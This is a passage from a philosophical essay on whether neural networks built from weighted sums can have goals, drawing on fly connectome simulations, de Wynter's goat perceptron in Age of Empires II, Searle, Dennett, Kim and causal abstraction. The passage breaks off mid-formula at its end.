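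The steering itself turns out to be familiar. The researchers wrote by hand the rule that turns the body in response to odour, and it amounts to

turn = V(l − r)

where l and r are the strengths of the odour on the left and right, and V is the activity of neurons that promote approach, weighed against those that promote avoidance. With V positive, this is Braitenberg's cart with crossed wires, and with V negative it is the cart that turns away. The network's contribution to steering by smell is the value of V, which was 1.41 in the intact fly. When the researchers removed the brain region that supplies it and simply fixed V at 1.44, the fly found every source in a test arena again. Minnick and colleagues therefore do not claim that the wiring computes the turn.

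When the researchers let some of the network's synapses weaken during foraging, it did more than a constant could. They paired an odour with a punishment signal six times, and V fell to −0.33. All 20 flies reached the odour before the training, and none did afterwards. At first, the punishment signal had the same effect without the odour. The flies learned to avoid the odour in particular only after the researchers reduced the strength of one class of synapses to 15%, which brought activity in the odour-learning region close to what experimenters measure in real flies.

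### Whether to give up human goals

A sceptic need not grant that a fly has goals. Extending the proboscis to sugar looks like a reflex, and following an odour may not be much better evidence of goals than the cart's behaviour. The parity reply requires a single case that certainly has goals and certainly fits the description. The description is well advanced for the fly, whose goals are doubtful, but nobody has a wiring diagram of the brain of a human, who certainly has goals. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that researchers have simulated one hemisphere of the human cortex with spiking neurons, though only in a highly reduced form. Conclusions about flies also don't automatically apply to people because, as Mineault points out, wiring that is much the same from fly to fly determines most of what a fly's brain does, whereas much in the mammalian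 cortex depends on learning.

Still, human neurons are the same general kind of cell as a fruit fly's, and anyone who thinks the weighted-sum description doesn't apply to them should be able to say why. Grzankowski and colleagues turn this into a dilemma for anyone who argues that a network's mechanism makes talk of its mental states superfluous. A complete account of a person's neurons would leave just as little for the person's desires to explain. So the sceptic must either accept that the argument also debunks human mental states or say why mechanistic and mental explanations compete in a network but not in a human.

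A few philosophers have come close to taking the first option. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that a mature neuroscience might replace our everyday talk of beliefs and desires, much as chemistry replaced alchemy. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Jerry Fodor, who wrote that if it isn't literally true that his wanting something causes him to reach for it, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world". The first option is consistent, but anyone who took it, including Marc Andreessen, would have to say that they don't have goals either, and could no longer use the objection to contrast machines with people.

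A sceptic may give a reply that the dilemma doesn't quite cover: I know that I want lunch without any theory of my neurons, and a full account of them wouldn't take that knowledge away. Nobody has this sort of knowledge about a network, so we have only the arithmetic to go on. This seems to me the best reply available to a defender of the superfluity version, and it explains why we should be more confident about people than about networks. But a sceptic who gives it must accept that a system can have goals even if weighted sums fully describe its workings. That contradicts the objection's premise that nothing made only of such sums has goals. The sceptic can then complain only that we lack evidence about networks, which evidence could answer. The reply also can't explain our confidence that animals have goals, since we don't know their goals by introspection.

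### What neurons do besides adding

The second option is to name a difference, and the most obvious one is that real neurons do more than add. Much of a neuron's input arrives on long branches, the dendrites, where nearby signals can strengthen one another before they reach the cell body. To measure how much this matters, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks in 2021 to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer model of one cell from a rat's cortex would fire (summarised in ELSC's *Paper of the month*, 2021). They needed a network of five to eight layers with about 1,000 artificial neurons in all, according to St Jules's *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* (2021). When they removed NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with a single intermediate layer was enough. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling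 human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given depth predicted the firing of model human cells less accurately than that of rat cells.

This counts against any claim that a brain and an artificial network are alike neuron for neuron. Shiu's equations leave out dendrites, and what works for a fly's small neurons may fail for large cortical ones. But the network that matched the cortical cell was itself made of weighted sums and nonlinearities. If it takes a thousand artificial neurons to match one real one, a brain is equivalent to a much larger network than its number of cells suggests, but it can still be described as weighted sums and nonlinearities. The size of the network needed also depends on the type of unit used. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) matched the same kind of cell with a few thousand adjustable numbers instead of millions, by using units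 with a memory that fades over time.

The match shows little about the cell, though, because large networks can approximate almost anything. Some network was bound to imitate the cell, and another could imitate a kidney or a thunderstorm. The description "weighted sums and nonlinearities" fits so many systems that it is easy to apply to brains, which helps the parity reply. For the same reason, we learn very little about a system from knowing that the description fits it.

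A second candidate is neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond to their other inputs. The simulations leave these out. One type of neuron, Usnea, is necessary for a real fly's response to sugar but did nothing important in Shiu's simulation, and Shiu and colleagues found evidence that it works by releasing a neuromodulator. The simulation also leaves out hunger, which in a living fly acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons after them. The simulated fly therefore responds to sugar in the same way however much it has eaten. This is a serious gap for the question of goals, because much of the reason to think a fly wants food is that it stops eating when it is full.

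Arithmetic can describe the effect of hunger, however. Suppose that hunger multiplies the strength of the sugar neurons' synapses by 1.5. Then 120 synapses have the effect of 180, which is enough to make the next neuron fire. In a well-fed fly, the same 120 synapses are too weak to do so. Attention in a transformer does something similar, since the weights that combine the tokens depend on the text. Hunger makes a fly's brain more complicated than Shiu's simulation, but addition and multiplication can still describe it.

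Animals also keep learning, whereas the weights of most language models stay fixed once people start using them. This difference is real, but a network that keeps adjusting its weights is still a network of weighted sums, and the rule for weakening synapses in Minnick's simulation was a few lines of arithmetic. Having a goal probably does not require continued learning, either. A patient with severe amnesia, who can no longer form lasting memories, can want a glass of water and go to the kitchen to get it.

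The hardest difference to dismiss is that a brain helps to keep a body alive. A fly that fails to find food dies, and its brain with it, while nothing comparable happens to a program that gives a bad answer. Grzankowski and colleagues think that a circulatory system is in principle irrelevant to having a mind, but they name the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) and Jaeger and colleagues (2024) as dissenters. If the dissenters are right and goals depend on keeping a body alive, then today's networks lack goals, but not because they compute weighted sums. A machine that worked by cogs or by looking up answers in a table would also lack a living body, while a living thing whose cells did nothing but add would have one. The sceptic would then be making a different argument, about life, which needs its own defence.

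### Being a sum and being described by one

A sceptic can accept all the similarities so far and deny that they matter. Weighted sums only model a neuron, the sceptic says, whereas an artificial network *is* weighted sums. Astronomers calculate the path of a planet, but the planet doesn't calculate anything. The sceptic adds that a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulated brain, or a network loosely inspired by one, to want anything.

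The first half of the retort leaves out that a running network, like Braitenberg's cart, is a physical machine. Electric charge moves through a chip's transistors, and engineers describe certain voltage patterns as numbers and certain changes in them as multiplications. Biologists likewise describe the charge that builds up on a neuron's membrane as a sum. Engineers have run the fly's wiring diagram on quite different devices. *FPGAFly* (2026) uses a single reprogrammable chip that holds 166,700 neurons, and *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) uses 12 Intel chips whose circuits imitate firing neurons. In both devices, the arithmetic describes electrical events, as it does in the fly.

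A difference of degree remains, since engineers design digital chips so that the arithmetic describes them exactly, while Shiu's equations describe a fly's neurons only roughly. But it is hard to see why an exact description would rule out goals. If it did, a chip with slightly unreliable transistors would be a better candidate for having goals than one that worked properly, and a person whose neurons happened to obey simple equations exactly would have no goals.

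The sceptic could also say that the rough fit matters because the equations leave out something in the neuron that goals depend on. That may be true, but the sceptic is then looking again for a difference between the brain and the network, and has to say what the equations leave out.

The storm is a better argument, at least against the simulated flies. Eon's fly eats a picture of a banana and gets no food from it, so its eating is no more real than the rain in a simulated storm. But some things are still real when simulated. A simulated calculator really adds, for example. The two sides disagree partly about whether goals are more like rain or more like addition. Many networks also don't simulate anything. A network that steers a robot to a charger moves a real robot to a real charger, whether or not it has goals.

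The parity reply therefore defeats the objection in its bare form. Either weighted sums are compatible with having goals, or people have none, and a sceptic who appeals to a body or to life is making a different argument. But the reply doesn't show that any network has a goal. Shiu's shuffled brains carried out the same operations as the original, and 99 out of 100 of them did not even respond to sugar. Showing that a particular network has a goal would require evidence about that network, such as how it behaves when circumstances change or what its internal states do.

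## A neural network built from goats in a video game

The parity reply is that weighted sums can also describe the brains of people, who certainly have goals. An argument of the same form can be made against attributing goals to language models, using something that seems certain to have no goals but could perform the same sums. Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, built a small neural network out of goats in a strategy game from 1999 and described it in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026). If a language model has goals because of the calculations it performs, then a large enough herd of goats performing the same calculations would have them too, and few people are ready to believe that.

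### Goats as bits

*Age of Empires II* comes with an editor in which players design maps and attach rules to them. De Wynter used these rules to make logic gates, the building blocks of computer chips. His web page, *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*, explains that each bit has two lanes, only one of which is in use at a time. A goat on the grass lane stands for 0 and a goat on the bridge stands for 1. When a gate fires, the rules remove the input goats and put a new goat on the correct output lane.

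A NAND gate outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. De Wynter made one from an AND gate followed by a NOT gate. Given 0 and 1, the AND gate puts a goat on the grass, and the NOT gate then puts one on the bridge. Extra goats on strips of ice signal when a gate is ready, so that it doesn't fire before all its inputs have arrived.

The network itself is a perceptron, an early type of artificial neuron, with two inputs and two weights. Each of these four numbers can only be +1 or −1, which a goat on the bridge or on the grass can represent. The product of two such numbers is +1 if they are the same and −1 if they differ. An XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs match, therefore does the multiplication. Two of these gates compute w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, and an AND gate does the rest:

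y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 1, and 0 otherwise

The sum can only be 2, 0 or −2, so the neuron outputs 1 only when both products are +1. With both weights at +1, that happens only if both inputs are +1, so the neuron computes the logical function "and". With weights of +1 and −1, it happens only if the first input is +1 and the second is −1. The weights have four possible settings, and learning "and" means finding the right one.

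To train the neuron, a larger circuit compares its output with the correct answer using an exclusive-or gate, and other gates then calculate new weights. Suppose the weights are +1 and −1 and both inputs are +1. The products are +1 and −1, so the neuron outputs 0 when it should output 1, and the second weight must change. De Wynter describes the network as built and trained in the game. On his web page, he adds that he had tested the training circuit in Verilog, a language for designing chips, and was still scripting it in the game.

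### From two weights to a language model

De Wynter built a neuron with two weights out of goats, although Gault (2026) wrote in *If AI Is Sentient Then So Is 'Age of Empires II'* that he had built a language model. A language model has billions of weights, and de Wynter relies on a proof to get from his neuron to a model of that size.

The first part of the proof shows that NAND gates are enough to build any circuit that turns a fixed number of bits into other bits. A chip stores each of a language model's numbers in a limited number of bits, so enough goat gates could compute the model's scores for the next token. The second part shows that the game is Turing-complete, meaning that with unlimited time and memory it could do any calculation a computer can. According to a summary of the proof, de Wynter matched the game to a universal machine from 1996 with only five internal states and five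 symbols. The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* explains that buildings serve as memory cells and active farms mark the machine's current state. Prices in the in-game market stop rising at 9,999, which keeps the economy running for ever.

The proof applies to an idealised game, since no real map has room for unlimited memory. Turing-completeness is not unusual, and *Turing Completeness and Sid Meier's Civilization* (2021) lists the card game Magic: The Gathering, Minesweeper and Microsoft PowerPoint as other examples. It extends the result beyond the two-weight neuron, because an ideal herd could produce any reply that a language model gives to a prompt. If a model needs 100 billion multiplications for each token, each multiplication takes 1,000 goat gates, and one gate fires every second, the herd would take about three million years to produce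 the first token.

### What de Wynter claims

De Wynter says he is arguing neither for nor against human-like attributes in language models, although several headlines presented the goats as proof that the models have none. He claims that such attributes are "empirically non-unique". Anything able to run the same calculation could show the same behaviour, including Lego or the population of Greater Boston, but people might interpret that behaviour differently. His examples include morality and the understanding of language, and the argument applies equally to goals. He concludes, in a passage that Gizmodo's *Frustrated Microsoft Researcher Uses Goats in ‘Age of Empires II’* quotes, that a large part of these attributes are "ascribed to them based on observer expectations".

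He therefore wants researchers to state explicitly what they are measuring and to start from a "null" assumption that language models are not unique in the relevant respect, instead of assuming that they have or lack the attribute. Researchers can observe that a model produces explanations of its own states, for example, but saying that it understands them is an ascription. Similarly, they could observe that a model tried a second password after the first one failed, but saying that it wanted to get in would be an ascription. The Decoder reports that he also revives Morgan's canon, a rule from nineteenth-century animal research against explaining behaviour by higher mental processes when a simpler explanation works. That brings him close to the superfluity version of the objection, though he uses the rule to limit what researchers may conclude and does not infer that the attributes are absent.

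He defends the null assumption by arguing that the alternatives are uninformative. If researchers assume that a model has some attribute and then find signs of it, their argument is circular. If they find none, they cannot tell whether the assumption was false or the experiment was bad. To show that the problem is common, he analysed 315 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for filtering. According to The Decoder, 57% assumed human-like attributes from the start and 36% reached matching conclusions. Of the 47 papers that studied such attributes directly, 77% concluded that models have them. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, had already found that human-like terms were widespread and increasing in a much larger collection of articles, though they think these terms are often useful.

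The 57% is probably too high, because de Wynter counted papers that ask whether models have an attribute as assuming that they do. A doctor who tests a child for measles doesn't assume that the child has it, so the charge of circularity also fails. A negative result tells the doctor a lot if the test usually detects measles in children known to have it. But de Wynter's complaint is more serious for goals, because researchers have no agreed set of machines with goals on which to check a test. They need to say in advance what would count as evidence for and against a goal, as he recommends.

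Other writers defend psychological descriptions of AI without replying to de Wynter directly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces many strongly anti-anthropomorphic views to misconceptions about human cognition and AI, and accepts that complicated objectives can emerge from simpler ones. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming argues in *Unconscious by default?* (2026) that we will need to understand these systems in psychological terms, and that this is "not wild anthropomorphism". Psychologists can use such terms and still meet de Wynter's demand, as long as they define them by what they measure.

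### A mill, a room and a nation

Philosophers have been making similar arguments for three centuries. In 1714 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception, so Leibniz concluded that perception could not come from machinery. But inspecting the cogs of a real mill one at a time wouldn't show that the mill grinds grain either, because the grinding depends on how the parts work together, as does the behavior of Braitenberg's cart.

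The most famous argument in this tradition is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. The replies are so good that people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker. The person still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the whole system, including the instructions and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the instructions and do all the work in their head, and would still not understand Chinese.

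Searle's argument is harder to apply to goals. Suppose the messages are about the price of a bicycle, and the instructions produce skilful haggling. The person in the room doesn't want a bicycle and doesn't know anyone is selling one. Yet the replies bring the price down, and they change when the seller changes tactics. The person's ignorance shows that the person isn't trying to buy a bicycle cheaply, but something in the room could still be organised to bring that about.

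Ned Block's example from 1978 is the closest to de Wynter's. Block imagined the people of China doing the work of a brain's neurons, passing signals to one another by radio and controlling an artificial body. He used the example to argue against functionalism, the view that mental states depend only on how a system's parts interact. He doubted that the nation as a whole would have a mind, and especially that it would have conscious experiences. De Wynter's Boston, whose residents text one another the steps of a language model's calculation, is much the same but has no body. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* lists other forerunners, including Anatoly Dneprov's 1961 story, in which a stadium full of people acts as a computer.

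De Wynter thinks an actual construction is easier to evaluate than a thought experiment. That is true of the neuron, which anyone can watch working. But people draw their conclusion from a language model made of goats, which is still a thought experiment.

### Size, speed and isolation

A version of the argument about goals would start from the premise that if a language model's calculations were enough to give it goals, a copy built from goats would have goals too. The copy would not have goals, so the calculations are not enough. De Wynter doesn't assert that the copy would lack goals, and that premise rests on how absurd the goats seem. The goats also differ from a chatbot in several ways, some of which are unrelated to what either is made of.

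The goats exist only inside a game that runs on ordinary computer chips, as ChatGPT does. The experiment therefore adds a layer of software without changing the physical material. A network made of Lego or the people of Boston would change the material, but nobody has built one.

The goat network's small size does more to make it seem goalless than the goats do. The goat neuron has two weights, half as many as Braitenberg's cart, and nobody would attribute a goal to a two-weight neuron on a chip either. A copy of a language model would need trillions of gates, which we can't picture, so we judge what it could do from the few dozen goats we can.

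The goats are also slow. A reader of Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) objected that if a program is conscious in a data centre, it is still conscious on a slower machine. Speed does matter for goals, but only relative to the surroundings. If Braitenberg's cart needed an hour to compare its two sensors, it would hit the wall before it turned. A controller that took a day to make each decision could not drive a car, but it could manage a reservoir's water level through the seasons.

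Finally, the goat neuron is isolated, since it receives two bits and puts a goat on a lane with no further effect. We can imagine a goat circuit as large and fast as necessary, connected to a village elsewhere in the game. Some goats register how much food is in store and where the enemy is, and others trigger the rules that send villagers to work. When raiders burn the farms, the villagers plant new ones across the river. When the raiders seize the river bank, the villagers build boats and fish.

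Someone watching the village could best predict its next move by supposing that whatever controls it is trying to keep the village fed. An observer who saw only the pens would be watching part of the same process, but would see goats appear and vanish with no idea what was coming next. The circuit is outcome-directed, and far more flexibly so than the cart. Now suppose that one group of goats represents a target amount of food, and that the circuit compares the stock with this target. If we move those goats to represent a larger amount, the village will build up a larger stock. The circuit then resembles the delivery robot that stores the kitchen's position, and it meets Shea's condition for being goal-directed.

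Feelings about whether something has a goal are a poor guide because they respond to appearances. This includes the feeling, which many people will still have, that the goats have no goal. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. People can just as easily make the opposite mistake with a climbing bean, which looks inert until a sped-up film makes it seem to search for its pole.

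De Wynter's own argument supports the same conclusion. If a chat window can create an impression of human-like attributes without changing the underlying calculation, goat pens can remove that impression without changing the calculation either. His argument weakens the intuition that the goats have no goals as much as it weakens the intuition that a chatbot has goals. Someone who accepts it can't use the apparent absurdity of attributing goals to the goats as evidence that the chatbot has none.

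### What Searle can still reply

Searle would not be impressed by the village. In 1992 he distinguished intrinsic features, which a thing has whatever anyone thinks, from observer-relative ones, which it has only because people treat it in a certain way. A coin's mass is intrinsic, but its being money is observer-relative. Searle put computation in the same group as money, and the goats show why. Suppose we decide that grass means 1 and the bridge means 0. The goats appear in exactly the same places as before, but the neuron that had learned "and" now computes "or", because it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. Nothing in the game makes one reading correct. (Whether people can read any program at all into any object is a further dispute.)

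Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses a related premise in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He calls computation a "mapmaker-dependent description" because a conscious agent has to divide continuous physical events into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that a program can simulate consciousness but can't produce it, however large the program gets. IBTimes UK's *DeepMind Scientist's Paper Claims AI Can Simulate Consciousness* reports that these are his personal views and that at least five papers have responded to them. His argument is about consciousness, and only its premise applies to goals. If a system computes only relative to an interpreter, then having a goal must involve more than computing. Otherwise, the system would have the goal only relative to an interpreter too.

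Even if Searle and Lerchner are right about computation, this doesn't settle whether the goat circuit has a goal. To avoid the objection that the food is only virtual, we could connect the circuit to a real greenhouse, where it opens the water valves when the soil dries out and switches to a second tank when the first runs empty. Which lane we call 1 determines whether we describe a gate as "and" or "or", but it doesn't affect the valves, so the tomatoes get their water either way. Moving the goats that store the target for soil moisture does change how wet the soil gets, whatever anyone takes those goats to mean.

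Searle also answered this, by distinguishing real mental states from "as-if" ones, such as the thirst of a lawn that needs watering. He held that a state is really mental only if it could in principle become conscious. On his view, the circuit behaves as if it wanted the tomatoes to have water, but it has no such want unless it could be conscious of it. His position is consistent, and it may explain why the goats still seem absurd after we allow for size, speed and isolation. Perhaps people can't believe that a herd could *feel* a want. But denying that the circuit has a goal then depends on denying that it is conscious and claiming that goals require consciousness. Someone who thinks that being goal-directed in Shea's sense is enough can agree with Searle about feelings and still attribute a goal to the circuit.

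*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that Lerchner, like Searle, leaves open whether a machine could be conscious because of its physical make-up. Both deny only that the right program is enough. To argue from this that today's networks lack goals, a sceptic must name a physical property that goals require and that chips lack. Controlling the greenhouse takes parts that respond to the soil, store a value and move a valve, and many materials can do this.

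The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jäger agrees with Lerchner but thinks his argument is not new. Jäger appeals instead to the need to stay alive, which was the hardest difference to dismiss in the case of the fly. *Świadomość AI to iluzja. Naukowiec Google'a podważa opowiastki bogoli* (2026), a Polish-language article in Spider's Web, reports that he traces all human motivation to the need to eat, breathe and make a constant physical effort to survive. This requirement depends more on what a system has to do to keep going than on what it is made of. A silicon robot that had to find its own electricity would come closer to meeting it than a slice of brain tissue that technicians keep alive in a dish.

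## A chess program and the levels at which it can be described

According to the superfluity version of the objection, the arithmetic already explains everything a network does, so there is nothing left for goals to explain. A chess program is a good test of this because people who play against one often talk about what it is trying to do, and researchers have looked inside one to see whether anything there corresponds to such talk.

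Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search procedure that tries out moves and replies. The network can also play without the search, by running once on a position and giving every legal move a probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies a version of the network with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a token. Without search, it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which few human players reach.

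### Winning the exchange

In chess, a player "wins the exchange" by giving up a bishop or a knight for a rook. A rook is worth about five pawns and a bishop about three, so the gain is about two pawns. Suppose the network moves its bishop to a square where it attacks a rook protected by a pawn. A spectator says that the network is trying to win the exchange.

We can predict a lot from that remark. If the rook stays where it is, the bishop will take it, even though the pawn will then take the bishop. If the rook moves to another square that the bishop attacks, the bishop will take it there. If the opponent leaves a queen undefended on the other side of the board, the network will take the queen instead, because a queen is worth more. And if a protected knight had stood in the rook's place, the network would have been much less likely to move the bishop there.

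The weights also determine all these moves, and we can use them to predict the moves more reliably than the spectator can. But each prediction requires the whole calculation, which takes several billion multiplications for one position, and we have to start again when the rook moves one square. We can't tell from the list of weights that the positions in which the bishop takes the rook have anything in common.

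The spectator's description also applies to other programs. A second network, trained from different random numbers, would have different weights. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no neural network and evaluated positions by rules its programmers had written. Both would probably take the rook. Leela's weights don't describe either program, but "it is trying to win the exchange" gives roughly the same predictions for any competent player, including a human.

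### Stances, patterns and levels

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Chess computers were one of his main examples from 1971 onwards. Nobody beats a good one by tracing its circuits, but players can predict its moves well by assuming that it will choose strong ones.

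Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. This view, called interpretationism, makes it easy for a system to count as having goals. Grzankowski and colleagues mention that on such a coarse account even chess computers might qualify as true believers. The view also seems to make goals a convenient fiction, a complaint Dennett answered in *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. For example, a million digits might alternate between 0 and 1 except for a few hundred errors. Describing the alternation and listing the errors takes far less space than listing every digit, so the pattern is real despite the errors.

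His main illustration was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. The rule for single cells explains everything that happens on the grid, but someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in 400 steps without applying the rule to any cell. People can also build a computer out of such patterns and have it play chess, and then the quickest way to predict which cells will switch on is to work out the best move.

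An earlier example of Dennett's bears directly on the superfluity version. He imagined Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so can predict the exact finger movements and vocal sounds with which the broker orders 500 shares. Dennett argued that the Martians miss something real unless they notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Someone who knows only Leela's weights is like the Martians. They can calculate that the bishop will go to a certain square, but they can't see that a different calculation in another program is aimed at the same rook.

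A drawback of this defence, which Dennett accepted, is that two people can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and there may be no further fact about which one is right. If one spectator says that Leela wants to win and another says that it wants to play like its training games, and both predict equally well, Dennett would not insist that one of them must be wrong.

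The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction in 1982 without mentioning beliefs or desires. He described any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. For Leela, the top level is choosing moves that tend to win, the middle level is whatever procedure the network has learned, and the bottom level is the electronics. Marr thought that nobody could understand vision by studying only neurons, just as nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers. But a cash register also has a top level, adding up prices, and few people think it has a goal. Marr's levels are a reason to expect useful descriptions above the arithmetic, but they can't be used to determine which of those descriptions attribute a goal.

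An example from Dennett shows where interpretationists and realists about representation still disagree. He reported that a programmer had said of a rival's chess program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful and described the program's play accurately, but the program stored no such rule. The tendency came from many other rules working together. An interpretationist can still attribute the goal to the program, but a realist, who thinks that having a goal requires an internal state that represents it, would say the remark describes only a habit.

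### "Just" multiplying matrices

Several philosophers think the weakness of the superfluity version lies entirely in the word "just". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the name "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks some capacity because its operations can be described in less impressive terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. Millière and Buckner think such an argument could succeed with evidence that a system of the kind described cannot have the capacity. For neural networks, they say, this evidence has to come largely from experiments on trained models.

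Cappelen and Dever compare the "Just an X" inference to arguing that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player. They also argue against the more careful sceptic, who adds that the low-level features fully explain all the system's functions. If these functions include understanding questions and changing one's mind, the sceptic has admitted that the system does these things; otherwise, the sceptic has assumed from the start that it doesn't.

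A sceptic about chess goals can escape this dilemma by describing the move neutrally, as a bishop going from one square to another. Everyone can accept that description without deciding whether the network wanted anything. The weights and the position fully explain the move in the sense that anyone can derive it from them. The sceptic then has to meet the two conditions that Grzankowski and colleagues set, by showing that this derivation competes with the spectator's explanation and that it is the better of the two.

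Grzankowski and colleagues argue that mechanistic explanations assume less but also tell us less, because people give them after the fact, they fit any output, and they predict nothing. This is true of the sentence "it's just matrix multiplication", which applies equally to Leela, a network that plays chess badly and one that recognises cats. But it isn't true of the actual list of weights, which we can use to predict every one of Leela's moves. The objection seems both simple and complete because it combines the simplicity of the sentence, which doesn't predict any particular move, with the completeness of the list, which contains no generalisations.

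*The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even the arithmetic is not the bottom level. Physically, a computer only changes voltages and magnetic states. The same string of bits can stand for a number, a word or a date, so saying that the machine multiplies matrices already describes it at a higher level. Someone who says "it isn't recognising dogs, it's just multiplying matrices" has no answer to "it isn't multiplying matrices, it's just changing voltages". The post proposes, as a general test, that if any machine that does either of two tasks can do the other with little extra effort, it is meaningless to ask which of the two a machine is "really doing".

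One reader objected in the comments that people used to think chess required general strategic thinking, until programs played it well with methods that were useless for anything else. The reader argued that it was therefore not crazy to say such a program merely executes a chess algorithm. The same reader imagined a program that prints a scream when someone presses a button, and said this would be no evidence of pain. Others observed that two tasks rarely match exactly. In a story that may be apocryphal, a network that seemed to detect tanks was responding to the brightness of the photographs. The post's author accepted that such descriptions are a matter of degree, and become truer as they hold in more circumstances and withstand more attempts to break them.

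The point about voltages holds despite these objections, and it is enough to show that arithmetic is not the only true description. The proposed test is less helpful for deciding whether a system has a goal. According to the post, a phone finds the shortest route to the pub because its owner can use it to do so, but the phone does not want to get to the pub. The reader who mentioned the scream recognised that having a goal depends at least partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

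### Did the plan or the numbers cause the move?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave an argument that would make the two explanations compete after all. He directed it at philosophers who think that mental states depend on brain states without being identical to them, but it works just as well for a network. Jenner and colleagues give a suitable puzzle. White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Suppose that Leela plays the knight move, and that partway through the calculation the network has encoded the coming mate on h4. Call that the plan. At that stage, the network's state consists of 768 numbers for each square, or 49,152 in all. Kim's reasoning then runs as follows:

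1. Those exact numbers were sufficient to cause the knight move.
2. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare coincidences such as two assassins hitting the same victim at once.
3. The plan is not identical to those exact numbers, because slightly different numbers could have encoded the same plan.
4. Therefore the plan did not cause the knight move.

Grzankowski and colleagues note that many philosophers would rather reject the second premise than accept that our wants cause nothing. The plan and the numbers are unlike two assassins, who could each have acted without the other, but this difference shows only that the case is unusual. Kim could still ask what the plan contributes.

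Interventionists such as James Woodward answer that one thing causes another if an intervention that changes the first would change the second. Christian List and Peter Menzies used a similar idea in 2009, requiring that the effect occur when the cause is present and not occur when it is absent. If we change one of the 49,152 numbers in the fifth decimal place, the network is no longer in the same exact state, but it still encodes the mate on h4 and plays the knight move. The exact numbers therefore fail the second requirement. If we remove the plan by overwriting the numbers that encode the mate, giving up the knight no longer gains anything, and the network plays a different move. The plan meets both requirements, so on this account the plan, rather than the exact numbers, causes the knight move.

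List and Menzies's result depends on the facts of the case. If the network gave two moves probabilities of 40.1% and 40.0%, a tiny change in the numbers could reverse their order, and the plan would not explain why it played one move rather than the other.

Critics have objected that nobody can change the plan while holding all the numbers fixed, so we can never test what the plan does by itself. Woodward replied that this demand is unreasonable. We don't test whether heat melts ice by raising the temperature while keeping the motion of the molecules the same. Kim's deeper reply was that causing something means producing it, and that facts about what would have happened otherwise are not enough to show causation.

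Siding with Kim helps the sceptic less than it seems. The voltages in the chip were also sufficient for the knight move, and slightly different voltages would have encoded the same numbers, so by the same four steps the weighted sums did not cause the move either. Kim avoided this conclusion by arguing that a state defined by its causal role is nothing over and above whatever fills that role, and so keeps its causal power. This argument covers the weighted sums, but Kim thought it also covered beliefs, desires and intentions. By 2005 the only mental states he thought it did not cover were conscious feelings. On his view, then, a goal can cause a chess move as long as something in the network fills the role of a goal.

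### When a network contains a variable

To say that something in the network "encodes a plan", we need a way to check it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base theirs on interventions. They start with two models: a low-level one, L, such as a network's neurons, and a high-level one, H, such as an algorithm with a few named variables. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is a causal abstraction of L if

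τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the maps cover. In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

They illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. An animal sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation, so two matching pairs count as "yes" and so do two mismatched pairs. The obvious algorithm has a variable B₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and a variable B₂ for the second pair, and it answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. A small network adapted from their example starts with four neurons:

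h₁ = f(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = f(x₂ − x₁)

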